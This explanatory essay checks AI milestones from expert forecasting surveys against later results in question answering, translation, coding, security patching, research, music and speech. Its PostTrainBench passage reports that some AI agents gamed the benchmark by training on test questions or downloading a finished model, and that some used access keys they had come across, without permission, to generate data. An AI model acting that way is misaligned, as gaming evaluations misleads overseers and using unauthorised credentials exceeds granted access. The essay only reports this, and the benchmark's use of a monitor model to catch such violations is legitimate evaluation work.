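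Alexander puts the correct answer for these tasks at three months, or "basically immediately". But the survey counts a milestone as feasible if it could be reached within a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within six months of the first answers. So if ChatGPT met these milestones, they were already feasible when people took the survey, and the correct answer was zero.

This slightly weakens Alexander's use of the five tasks as a control group, which was meant to test whether respondents gave future dates for finished tasks merely because the question was strange. The five were also finished in the survey's sense, though nobody had announced it. They are still a useful comparison, because respondents could have looked up a published result but not ChatGPT.

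The misses are also hard to blame on a lack of information about distant events, because many respondents worked in machine learning when large language models were already writing fluent text. For questions without definite answers, the median respondent in 2022 gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years, the same as in 2016.

### "Better than an expert"

The factoid milestone requires a system to use the internet to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert on the topic who also has internet access. Levermore counted it as met in February 2023, and Alexander dated it to 2022.

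Two careful judges could still disagree about whether AI has reached this milestone. One of the survey's example questions is about the poisonous substance in oleander plants. A botanist with a browser will answer "oleandrin", and so will a chatbot. A judge who cares only about accuracy will call this a draw, which doesn't count as "better". Another judge may call it a win for the chatbot because it answered in two seconds or added a useful warning about pets.

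The survey's other example question is how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. The usual answer is three native species, including the slow worm, a legless lizard that many people mistake for a snake. The number is higher if introduced species such as the wall lizard are counted. An expert would probably explain this, and that answer is arguably better than a system's reply of "three", even though "three" is the expected answer.

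A system also has very little room to beat an expert on accuracy. These questions are by definition easy to look up, so an expert with a browser should get nearly all of them right. If the expert got 98% right and the system 99%, a test would need about 2,300 questions for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test would also need experts on oleanders, lizards and every other subject in the questions, since the comparison is with an expert on "the relevant topic".

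The word "any" makes the task harder still. If it means every question, one silly mistake fails the system, and no human expert would pass either. If it means questions of any kind, the system only has to do better on average. The second meaning seems more natural, because respondents were presumably imagining a useful system rather than an infallible one.

ChatGPT's inability to search the web at its release also counts against the 2022 date. It answered from what it had learned in training, so it could not have "found the answers on the internet" in the sense the question seems to intend. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which combined an OpenAI model with web search, arrived in February 2023, still about half a year before the 2016 survey's 50% year.

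Later tests suggest that systems with web search come close to careful people but don't clearly beat them. OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA test consists of short factual questions that the company's earlier models often got wrong. As a check, OpenAI had another person answer 1,000 of them, and about 94% of the answers matched the key. In March 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 90% for a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. The comparison is rough because these questions are harder than the survey's and the people checking them were not experts on each topic.

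Results from ordinary use are less favorable. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a review of about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. But news changes quickly, and the review covered consumer products, while the milestone concerns the best system a rich laboratory could build. The journalists also did not have experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows how many problems a human's quick answers would have contained.

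The factoid milestone is *met in part*, with the core of the task reached in February 2023. It would count as fully met, and early, on a reading that gives credit for speed and breadth, but as late on one that requires greater accuracy than an expert's, because the 50% year in the 7.2-year forecast passed in 2023 without such a demonstration.

### Questions with less definite answers

Open-ended factual questions have the same expert standard. One of the survey's examples is what it means if the lights dim when a microwave starts, and another is when home insurance covers a new roof. Two correct answers can differ in quality, so a system has more room to beat an expert by explaining clearly. But answers can also be dangerous. Dimming lights may be harmless or may be a sign of a loose connection, and an electrician would know which follow-up question to ask.

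Levermore and Alexander both counted this milestone as met too, and Alexander again dated it to 2022. That would be more than three years early, as the 2016 forecast was for the spring of 2026. AI systems can clearly do the core of the task, but *met as worded* would require a comparison in which experts with web access answer the same questions and blind judges prefer the system's answers. Without that comparison, the milestone is *met in part*.

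The third kind of question has no definite answer. Examples are how safe it is to see a chiropractor and what causes the demographic transition (the fall in death rates and then birth rates as countries develop). A system only has to give "good answers" and does not have to beat anyone or search the web, so this is the least demanding of the three as worded.

Respondents nevertheless expected this milestone last, in both 2016 and 2022, perhaps because they thought a machine would struggle where there was no single fact to retrieve. Language models tended to have more trouble with questions about a date or a number, where any invented detail is easy to spot. A good answer about chiropractors sets out the evidence and the disagreement in fluent prose, which these models did well early.

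This milestone is *met as worded*, with a demonstration date of 30 November 2022, about three and a half years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. "Good" is a matter of judgment, and ChatGPT gave some bad answers, but so do knowledgeable people. In the fixed-probabilities framing, answers to this question became about five years shorter between 2022 and 2023, by the trimmed mean Grace and colleagues report (95% confidence interval one to nine years). The 2023 respondents had presumably tried ChatGPT.

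### Translation

According to the abstract of the 2016 survey's paper, AI would "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024. Grace and colleagues also labelled their chart of these forecasts as showing when AI would match experts or professionals. But the standard in the survey question is much lower. The system only has to match a bilingual person who is "unskilled at translation". It must do so across most popular languages, even difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic, and with most kinds of writing.

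Levermore and Alexander both judged the translation milestone unmet in 2023. In July 2024, Jianhao Yan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators, but more than experienced ones. They tested translation between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi, using news, technical and biomedical texts. Junior translators should be better than bilinguals with no training, so GPT-4 probably exceeded the milestone's standard in these languages.

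GPT-4 did worse where it had less training data, and the study did not include Czech, Arabic, fiction or everyday conversation. The milestone is therefore *met in part*. The evidence appeared within weeks of the 50% year, mid-2024, when GPT-4 was already more than a year old. Strictly, the milestone as fully worded was late. But only a broad enough test is missing, and it would be surprising if the best systems of 2026 failed one. This forecast was probably the closest in the group.

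The other two translation tasks concern languages that a system has hardly seen. In one, the system gets unlimited subtitled films in a new language, plus ordinary training data for other languages, and has to learn to translate speech in the new language. No public result meets this description, so the milestone is *not shown*, and it has been late since mid-2026. The lack of a result is weak evidence about feasibility, because a language with that many subtitled films normally has plenty of written translations too, and a laboratory has little reason to ignore them.

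The last task resembles deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs with the Rosetta Stone. The system gets one document in both English and a newly discovered, difficult language, and must translate another text as well as a team of human experts. Every word in the new text also appears in the document, so the hard part is working out the grammar and choosing between meanings.

The closest experiment used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. The models translated worse than a person who had studied the same material. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated about as well as that person.

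A grammar book explains the rules, which the Rosetta Stone did not, but Seth Aycock and colleagues found later in 2024 that the explanations helped very little. Nearly all the benefit came from the book's translated examples. A bilingual document consists entirely of translated examples, so a model might do almost as well with one. Still, one learner is a much lower standard than a team of experts, and the milestone remains *not shown*. Its 50% year in the 2016 survey was 2033, so it is pending.

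## Writing software and doing machine learning research

The 2016 survey had two programming milestones, both about the size of a textbook exercise. In 2023 the organisers added five harder ones. The last is to carry out a machine learning study and write it up, which is a large part of the respondents' own work. Respondents in every survey also forecast when AI could take over the whole job of "AI researcher".

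| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort long lists of numbers | 2022 (6.2 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 (8.2 years) | 2028 or earlier |
| Build a website that takes payments | not asked | 2028 or earlier |
| Fine-tune an open language model | not asked | 2028 or earlier |
| Find and patch a security flaw | not asked | 2033 or earlier |
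| Replicate a conference paper | not asked | 2035 (12 years) |
| Write an acceptable conference paper | not asked | 2042 (19 years) |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | between 2050 and 2116 |

Grace and colleagues list the security flaw task last among those that respondents expected within ten years, so its expected date is probably close to the ten-year limit.

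### Code for simple algorithms

To reach the Python milestone, a system must write concise, efficient and readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort. Quicksort picks one number from a list, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind it, then repeats this on each side. In Grace and colleagues' wording, the system gets only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists "undergoing sorting by quicksort".

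OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, achieved the core of this milestone in July 2021. Mark Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 short programming problems, each with an English description and a set of tests for the finished code. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one passing program for 70.2%. GPT-3, the general language model it was built from, solved none. Quicksort is easier than many of these problems and appears in many public programs, so Codex would have had little trouble writing it.

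The condition about examples involves inferring an algorithm from its intermediate steps. Suppose the list is 3 5 1 4 2 and quicksort picks the first number. It turns the list into 1 2 3 5 4 and then 1 2 3 4 5. Insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and puts it in place, gives 1 3 5 4 2, then 1 3 4 5 2, then 1 2 3 4 5. A system that sees several such sequences has enough information to work out which procedure produced them. Chen's team described each problem in words, sometimes with sample inputs and outputs, and did not test whether Codex could make this inference.

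Codex's training data also included many copies of quicksort, and a respondent in 2016 may have taken "given only" to rule that out. A stricter test would use a newly invented sorting procedure. Current systems would very likely pass, but without such a test the milestone is *met in part*. Codex met the core of the milestone about three years before the 50% year.

The sorting milestone sounds similar but is about what a neural network can learn to do by itself. The network has to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, efficiently and "without being given the form of the solution". Researchers have trained networks on short lists and got them to sort long ones, but typically by showing them the intermediate steps of a known algorithm, which reveals the form of the solution. The judges in Alexander's comparison credited ChatGPT with this milestone. A chatbot can write a program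 that sorts lists of any length, but it learned how from human programs. If that counted, Codex would have met the milestone in 2021, a year early. The milestone's wording seems to exclude solutions learned this way, so the verdict is *not shown*, and the milestone has been late since the autumn of 2022. This is weak evidence that the task is infeasible, since researchers have had little reason to pursue it once models could simply write the program.

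### A website that takes payments

For this milestone, the system must take a set of specifications and build the pages that customers see, the program on the server and a "secure payment integration", with no further human input. "Integration" probably means connecting the site to an existing payment company such as Stripe, as most human developers do.

By early 2025 companies were selling most of this. Lovable, a Swedish start-up, let customers describe a site in ordinary English and had a model write it, including the connection to Stripe. But customers usually went back and forth with the model and supplied the secret keys to their Stripe accounts. The keys could reasonably be part of the specifications, but the customers' follow-up messages count as additional input.

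Security is harder to check, because a site can process payments correctly and still leak card details. In February 2025 Mark Vero and colleagues published BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of an application from a specification. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a working program 62% of the time. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

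Those models are now well out of date, and they had no chance to run and fix their code. An agent in late 2026 can do both, so it probably fails much less often. But to demonstrate this convincingly, someone would need to give an agent the specifications, leave it to work alone, and then have a security tester attack the finished site. Until then the milestone is *met in part*. Its core was reached in early 2025, about three years before the latest date consistent with the forecast.

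### Fine-tuning a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured almost exactly what the fine-tuning milestone describes. It gave an AI agent ten hours and one H100 graphics processor to improve a small open model's score on a test. The model had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. The agent had to write its own code and either find training data on the web or make it. The benchmark used four models and seven tests, for 28 combinations.

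The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to tests on which the developers had gained less from training, so a ten-point gain counts four times as much on a test where they had gained 20 points as on one where they had gained 80.

Part of the improvement is possible without training. An untrained model often fails because it doesn't answer in the required format, and showing it a few worked examples in the prompt raised the average score to 18.1%. The best agent's average was only about five points higher. But formatting examples can't explain the gain on function calling, where the model must write a correct command for another program. The score there was just 1.7% with worked examples, and Claude Opus 4.6 got it to 75.9%.

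In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model, Gemma 3 4B, on the programming problems from the Codex study. It first tried training on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and the model scored 28.7%. After the agent trained again on 30,000 examples, the score reached 37.3%. Before any of this training, the model had solved none of a small sample of the problems. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

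Results varied widely from run to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but the same agent averaged only 31% on that test across all four models. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for violations and gave each offending run the untrained model's score.

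The best agents have since come closer to the developers. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a study of a new method for such agents, includes results for several of the same models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The official version scored 44.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on function calling but scored 14% on creative writing, compared with 49% for the official version.

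Strictly, the agents got more than the "one-sentence description" in the milestone. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists what PostTrainBench supplies: the base model, the target test, a way to run the test and a limit on computing power. But a predetermined test is part of the milestone, and a time limit and a ban on cheating make the job harder. Nobody told the agents how to train a model. The wording does not require a system to succeed every time, so one success is enough. The milestone is *met as worded*, with a demonstration date of March 2026. If its 50% year was 2028, it came about two and a half years early.

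### Finding and patching a security flaw

One milestone requires an AI system to find and patch a security flaw, without help, in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a two-year contest for such systems called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human intervention on copies of real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

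A planted flaw does not quite fit the milestone, because it exists only in the organisers' copy of the code. But the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. Those 11 are the best evidence that the milestone has been reached. However, the organisers supplied harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to the code under test, which is more help than one sentence. DARPA also did not match the 11 patches to projects in its summary of the results, so some may be in software with fewer users than the milestone requires.

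Other companies have used AI to repair software that is clearly popular. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, fixed 12 security flaws in a January 2026 release. The start-up AISLE said that its system had found all 12 and that the maintainers had accepted the system's patches for five of them. In October 2025 Google reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, though, and the company did not say how many they had rejected.

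That filtering matters because unfiltered reports can be very bad. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports he received looked like careless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports that year described a real flaw. Most of the AI reports presumably came from people pasting in ordinary chatbots' answers, so they are weak evidence of what the best laboratory could build.

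DARPA's contest showed that systems can do the work alone, and the OpenSSL fixes showed that AI patches can be good enough for critical software. No single public result clearly shows both, so the milestone is *met in part*, with its core reached in August 2025, up to eight years before the 50% year. The missing evidence is mostly documentation, which a top laboratory could probably supply now.

### Replicating a study

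The standard here is that of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event in which teams check published papers. Teams may use the original authors' code, and they write a report on which of a paper's main claims hold up.

Two benchmarks come close to this, one harder than the Challenge and one easier. In OpenAI's PaperBench, published in April 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference without seeing the authors' code. The original authors helped write the marking schemes, which had 8,316 items in all. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, even machine learning PhD students scored only 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 27%. The agents tested are now a year and a half old.

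In CORE-Bench, agents get the code and data from a published study and must run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent in 2024 scored 21% at the hardest level, where it had to work out how to install and run everything itself. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, one of the benchmark's creators, announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95% after he corrected grading errors by hand, and declared the benchmark solved.

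Rerunning code is the easier part of a replication. A good entry to the Challenge may also vary the settings, try another dataset or notice that a claim depends on one lucky choice. CORE-Bench does not test these skills, and its studies come from medicine and social science as well as computer science. The milestone is therefore *met in part*. Counting from December 2025, AI reached the core of the milestone nearly ten years before the 50% year. This lead is more doubtful than the one for fine-tuning, because a strict judge could say that the core of a replication is deciding what to check.

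### Writing a paper that a conference would accept

For the paper milestone, the system is given a one-sentence research question. With no further human help, it must run a study that helps answer the question and produce a paper that one of the field's main conferences "could" accept.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two companies whose AI-written papers passed peer review. One of them, Sakana AI in Tokyo, submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Its staff had picked them from a larger batch written by its AI Scientist-v2 system. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference, and Sakana judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

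Intology's system Zochi did better, with a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript and took part in the internal review and the reply to reviewers.

An acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees judge some of the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If it submits 20 papers and each has a 10% chance of getting in, it has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. A paper with a 10% chance "could" be accepted, so it meets the literal wording of the milestone, but the more natural reading is that the paper should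 be about as good as those the conference usually accepts.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried another method. They gave an agent the research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent could not find the answers online. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is given unexpected data. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's work.

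The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days each, with $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. The authors scored the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). One reviewer said the agent had tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines on their own, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. Their judgment was much worse. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. It dropped its most ambitious idea early, after a small test, and finished with nearly two thirds of its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the design.

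The reviewers may have been harsh, because they had their own favoured approach to each question and knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. The organisers had also intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

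Two papers are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of the stronger models that have come out since. Their result still makes it unlikely that mid-2026 systems could reliably produce good papers on questions that someone else had chosen.

Twelve collaborators also made predictions before the runs. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, and neither agent did. These forecasters worked on AI research, evaluation or policy and were predicting events only weeks away, yet they underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

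The milestone is *met in part* because a leading conference accepted a paper largely produced by an AI system in May 2025, 17 years before the 50% year. The milestone as worded is still pending. This lead is the least certain in the group, since it rests on a single acceptance and the more careful test ended in two rejections.

### The job of AI researcher

Each survey also asked when machines could do the job of "AI researcher" better and more cheaply than people. The 2022 AI Impacts form lists that job last of four, after truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson.

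For 2016, Grace and colleagues printed the forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher only by the region where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Respondents from Europe gave a 50% chance of this within 80 years, compared with 109 years for those from Asia and 124 for those from North America. The 2022 and 2023 surveys have no printed number for this forecast. In the 2023 chart, its date is later than those for automating the job of surgeon and solving the Millennium Prize problems (2050), but earlier than the date for automating all jobs (2116). The date was earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues note that it had also moved earlier since 2016, while the dates for the other three occupations had moved later.

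Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of writing an acceptable paper by 2042, but expected it to take at least eight more years, and perhaps several decades, to replace the people who write them. Some gap makes sense, because researchers also choose questions, supervise students and decide when to abandon a project. But respondents may also have found it harder to imagine losing their own job than other people's. In 2023 they skipped the question about their own job more often than any other, though about 90% still answered it. And when they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, it was most often in computing and mathematics.

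In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a post that September on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% that February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

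These figures show that AI does a large and fast-growing part of the work, but not that it could do the whole job. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI takes over 80% of that, they save 24% of their time. This makes them about a third more productive but leaves them about three quarters of the job. Claude led its share of the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

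Outsiders cannot easily check such claims either. OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models does not mention this. None of the companies has compared the performance and cost of an AI system with those of a human researcher across a full range of research work. Automation of the occupation is therefore *not shown*, and every survey's forecast date for it is still decades away.

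How far off it is depends partly on what AI research consists of. Agents already beat human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as finding faster ways to train a small language model. If most progress at the leading laboratories comes from improving such scores, AI could speed up the field greatly while still writing poor papers. If progress depends on choosing the right question and recognising a dead end, the two rejected papers are a better guide. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development is of each kind, and the laboratories, which could find out, have not published a breakdown.

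## Songs, speech, images and best-selling fiction

The 2016 survey also asked about eight milestones in songs, speech, images and fiction. Two refer to a chart: a song good enough for the US Top 40, and a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. The other six depend on what people can hear or see.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
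| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 (11.4 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Produce a song that could pass for a particular artist's | 2027 (10.8 years) | 2028 or earlier |
| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 (9 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 (7.8 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 (11.6 years) | 2033 or earlier |
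| Recognize an object after seeing it once | 2025 (9.4 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Group unseen objects into classes | 2020 (raw median, 4.5 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 (33 years) | 2033 or earlier |

In February 2023 Levermore judged that AI had reached the transcription, scene and grouping milestones, but not the other five.

### A song for the Top 40

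The system must compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output all of it as an audio file. Answers depended heavily on the framing. According to Levermore, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of doing this within ten years when asked to name a year, but only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was in the next ten years.

OpenAI's Jukebox generated audio with singing in April 2020, but the sound was rough and the songs lacked repeating choruses. In spring 2024 the start-ups Suno and Udio offered generators that turned a short text description into a polished recording with vocals.

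Songs made largely with such tools began to enter charts in 2025, though these charts measure very different things. The Express Tribune's *AI singer breaks Billboard barrier* (2025) described Xania Monet, a virtual singer whose creator, the poet Telisha Jones, used Suno. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* covered Breaking Rust, a country act with no known human singer. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) covered IngaRose, an R&B act.

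| Song | Chart position | What the chart measures |
|---|---|---|
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?" by Xania Monet, November 2025 | No. 30, Adult R&B Airplay | Radio play in one genre |
| "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, November 2025 | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales | Paid downloads in one genre |
| "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, April 2026 | No. 1, iTunes (US and global) | Paid downloads from one shop |
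| "Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin, summer 2026 | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100 | US streams, radio play and sales in all genres |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" by Meomuru, November 2026 | No. 1, Melon Top 100 | Popularity on one Korean streaming service |

Few people buy downloads now, so a download chart is easy to enter. About a thousand sales are enough for the country sales chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Drake and Don Toliver's "Solar Eclipse" sold about a thousand copies in its first week, but it entered the Hot 100 at No. 5 because it also had 15.1 million streams, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Taylor Swifts Patient Zero Spends Second Week at No. 1* (2026). Breaking Rust had about 1.6 million US streams when it entered Billboard's Emerging Artists chart, according to Thubron's *This AI country singer just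 became Billboard's number one*.

"US Top 40" most naturally means the first 40 places of the Hot 100, so "Rubberz" came closest. Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper, released it in June 2026 and at first denied using AI. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) set out the evidence that he had. The producer Medasin showed that he could easily reproduce the song's vocal style with Treblo, an AI song generator, and that the filename of an early snippet included Treblo's former name. Treblo then released a detector for its own output, which rated the song "Very likely Treblo". The company says the detector's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, but a positive result doesn't show how much of the work a person did.

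People still disagree about how much of "Rubberz" was made by humans. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* called the song fully AI-generated, but Fenix Flexin now says that AI played no part in the recording process. In Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce*, Treblo's co-founder said his service had probably generated the entire track, a claim that also promotes Treblo. The musicians interviewed in POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) all thought Fenix Flexin had used AI, but disagreed about how much.

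### Good enough for a chart, and on it

A song can be good enough for the Top 40 without reaching it. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants were divided into eight groups and could also see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but luck decided much of the rest. One song came first in one group and 40th in another.

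It seems fair to call a song good enough if it would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Top 40 with the promotion that a typical contender gets. By that standard, "Rubberz" could still qualify despite peaking at No. 58, because it might have reached No. 35 with better luck. But it had advantages that most songs lack. Its singer belonged to a well-known rap group, an influential independent label released it, and the argument about AI brought it months of publicity.

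Meomuru had no famous singer, which makes its success better evidence of quality. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* traced its rise from background music in short videos to No. 29 on 2 October and No. 1 on 13 November, ahead of girl groups with devoted fans. Its two professional producers wrote the lyrics themselves. JoongAng credits AI with the melody, arrangement and vocals, while The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) mentions AI only for the vocals and says that people did the songwriting and editing. In both accounts, the system did not compose the whole song. It is also unclear how the ballad's success in Korea would translate to the American market.

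People also choose which generated songs to release. Suno alone produces 7 million songs a day, according to Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026). That is about 2.5 billion a year, so a few hits are weak evidence of how good the typical song is. But the milestone requires only one good song, and a rich laboratory could generate thousands of candidates and test them on listeners.

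The milestone is about popularity, so critics are a poor guide to whether it has been reached. Stereogum called "Rubberz" "genuinely terrible". Brooks's highest rating in *Capsule Reviews of Notable AI-Generated Songs* was three out of five, for a song with a human lead singer.

Chart rules may soon make the result harder to observe. Since August 2026, Australia's official charts have excluded songs that AI wholly or mainly created (The Straits Times, *Australia bans AI-generated songs from top music charts*, 2026). The change followed a dance cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI vocals and drums, which peaked at No. 2 on the chart for Australian singles, according to My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026). Sweden had already barred an AI-made song from its chart (Digital Trends, *Australia's music charts just banned AI made songs*).

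IFPI, the international record industry body, wants charts to accept a song made with AI only if it is "substantially human-made", comes from an authorised AI service and raises no suspicion of chart manipulation. Charts in the Middle East and North Africa have adopted these conditions, according to Khaleej Times' *Should AI-powered songs rank on music charts?* (2026). If Billboard did the same, a song that fully met the milestone could not appear in the Top 40, however popular it was.

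Fraud, however, can inflate play counts. The streaming service Deezer estimated in 2025 that seven in ten plays of AI-generated tracks on its platform were fraudulent, Thubron reported. The reliability of a chart position therefore depends on how well the chart screens out fake plays.

The Top 40 milestone is *met in part*. Its core, a largely AI-generated song that a mass audience chooses to hear, was reached in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the 50% year. The milestone as worded is still pending, because "Rubberz" peaked 18 places below the Top 40 and nobody has established how much of it a person made.

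### A song by a particular artist

The other song milestone is to produce a song that experienced listeners "can't distinguish" from a new one by, for example, Taylor Swift. In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd. It spread widely before streaming services took it down at the request of Universal, both artists' label. But Ghostwriter had written and sung the song himself, and used AI only to change his voice into theirs.

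Generators could produce the rest by 2024. Suno and Udio discouraged users from naming artists in their prompts, but the major labels sued that June, alleging that the services could imitate human artists across genres. Imitating a style is easier than fooling fans, who know an artist's phrasing, favourite subjects and usual collaborators.

Most listening tests have addressed an easier question, whether people can tell that a song is AI-generated at all. Music Times reported that 97% of people failed to tell AI music from human music in a blind test by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos in November 2025. That figure overstates how hard the music was to tell apart, because participants heard three tracks and apparently had to judge all of them correctly. Someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time. A song that passes for human-made also won't necessarily be a hit, since most human-made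 songs never chart.

A 2025 study by Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues comes closer to the milestone. Listeners heard pairs of songs, one human and one from Suno, and had to pick out the AI song. They did little better than chance when the pairs were random, but were right about two thirds of the time when the two songs were similar. A fake Taylor Swift song and a real one would be an extremely similar pair, so fans might well do better still.

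A proper test would mix generated songs with an artist's unreleased ones and play them to dedicated fans, which would require the artist's help. Without such a test, this milestone is *met in part*. AI met the core of it around spring 2024, when it could both generate a complete song and copy a voice. The full milestone is pending, with a 50% year of 2027.

### Reading aloud and transcribing

A system reaches the reading milestone when it can record a written passage so well that "an expert listener" can't distinguish the recording from a voice actor's. In December 2017 listeners rated the naturalness of sentences from Google's Tacotron 2 at 4.53 out of 5 on average, and a professional speaker's recordings at 4.58. Xu Tan and colleagues at Microsoft closed the gap in May 2022 with their NaturalSpeech system. When judges compared it with human recordings of the same sentences, the average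 difference was 0.01 points on a seven-point scale.

The human in that comparison was a volunteer who reads audiobooks, and the judges heard one sentence at a time. A long passage is harder because a good actor builds up to a joke or changes pace as a scene becomes tense. Later tests have used more voices, but the judges were still ordinary listeners. Nadine Lavan and colleagues reported in 2025 that people took cloned voices for human 58% of the time and real voices 62%.

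That difference is small, but a voice director or sound engineer might notice things that most people miss. The reading milestone is *met in part*. Its core was reached in May 2022, three years before the 50% year, but the milestone as worded is late because the 50% year passed without a convincing test on expert listeners.

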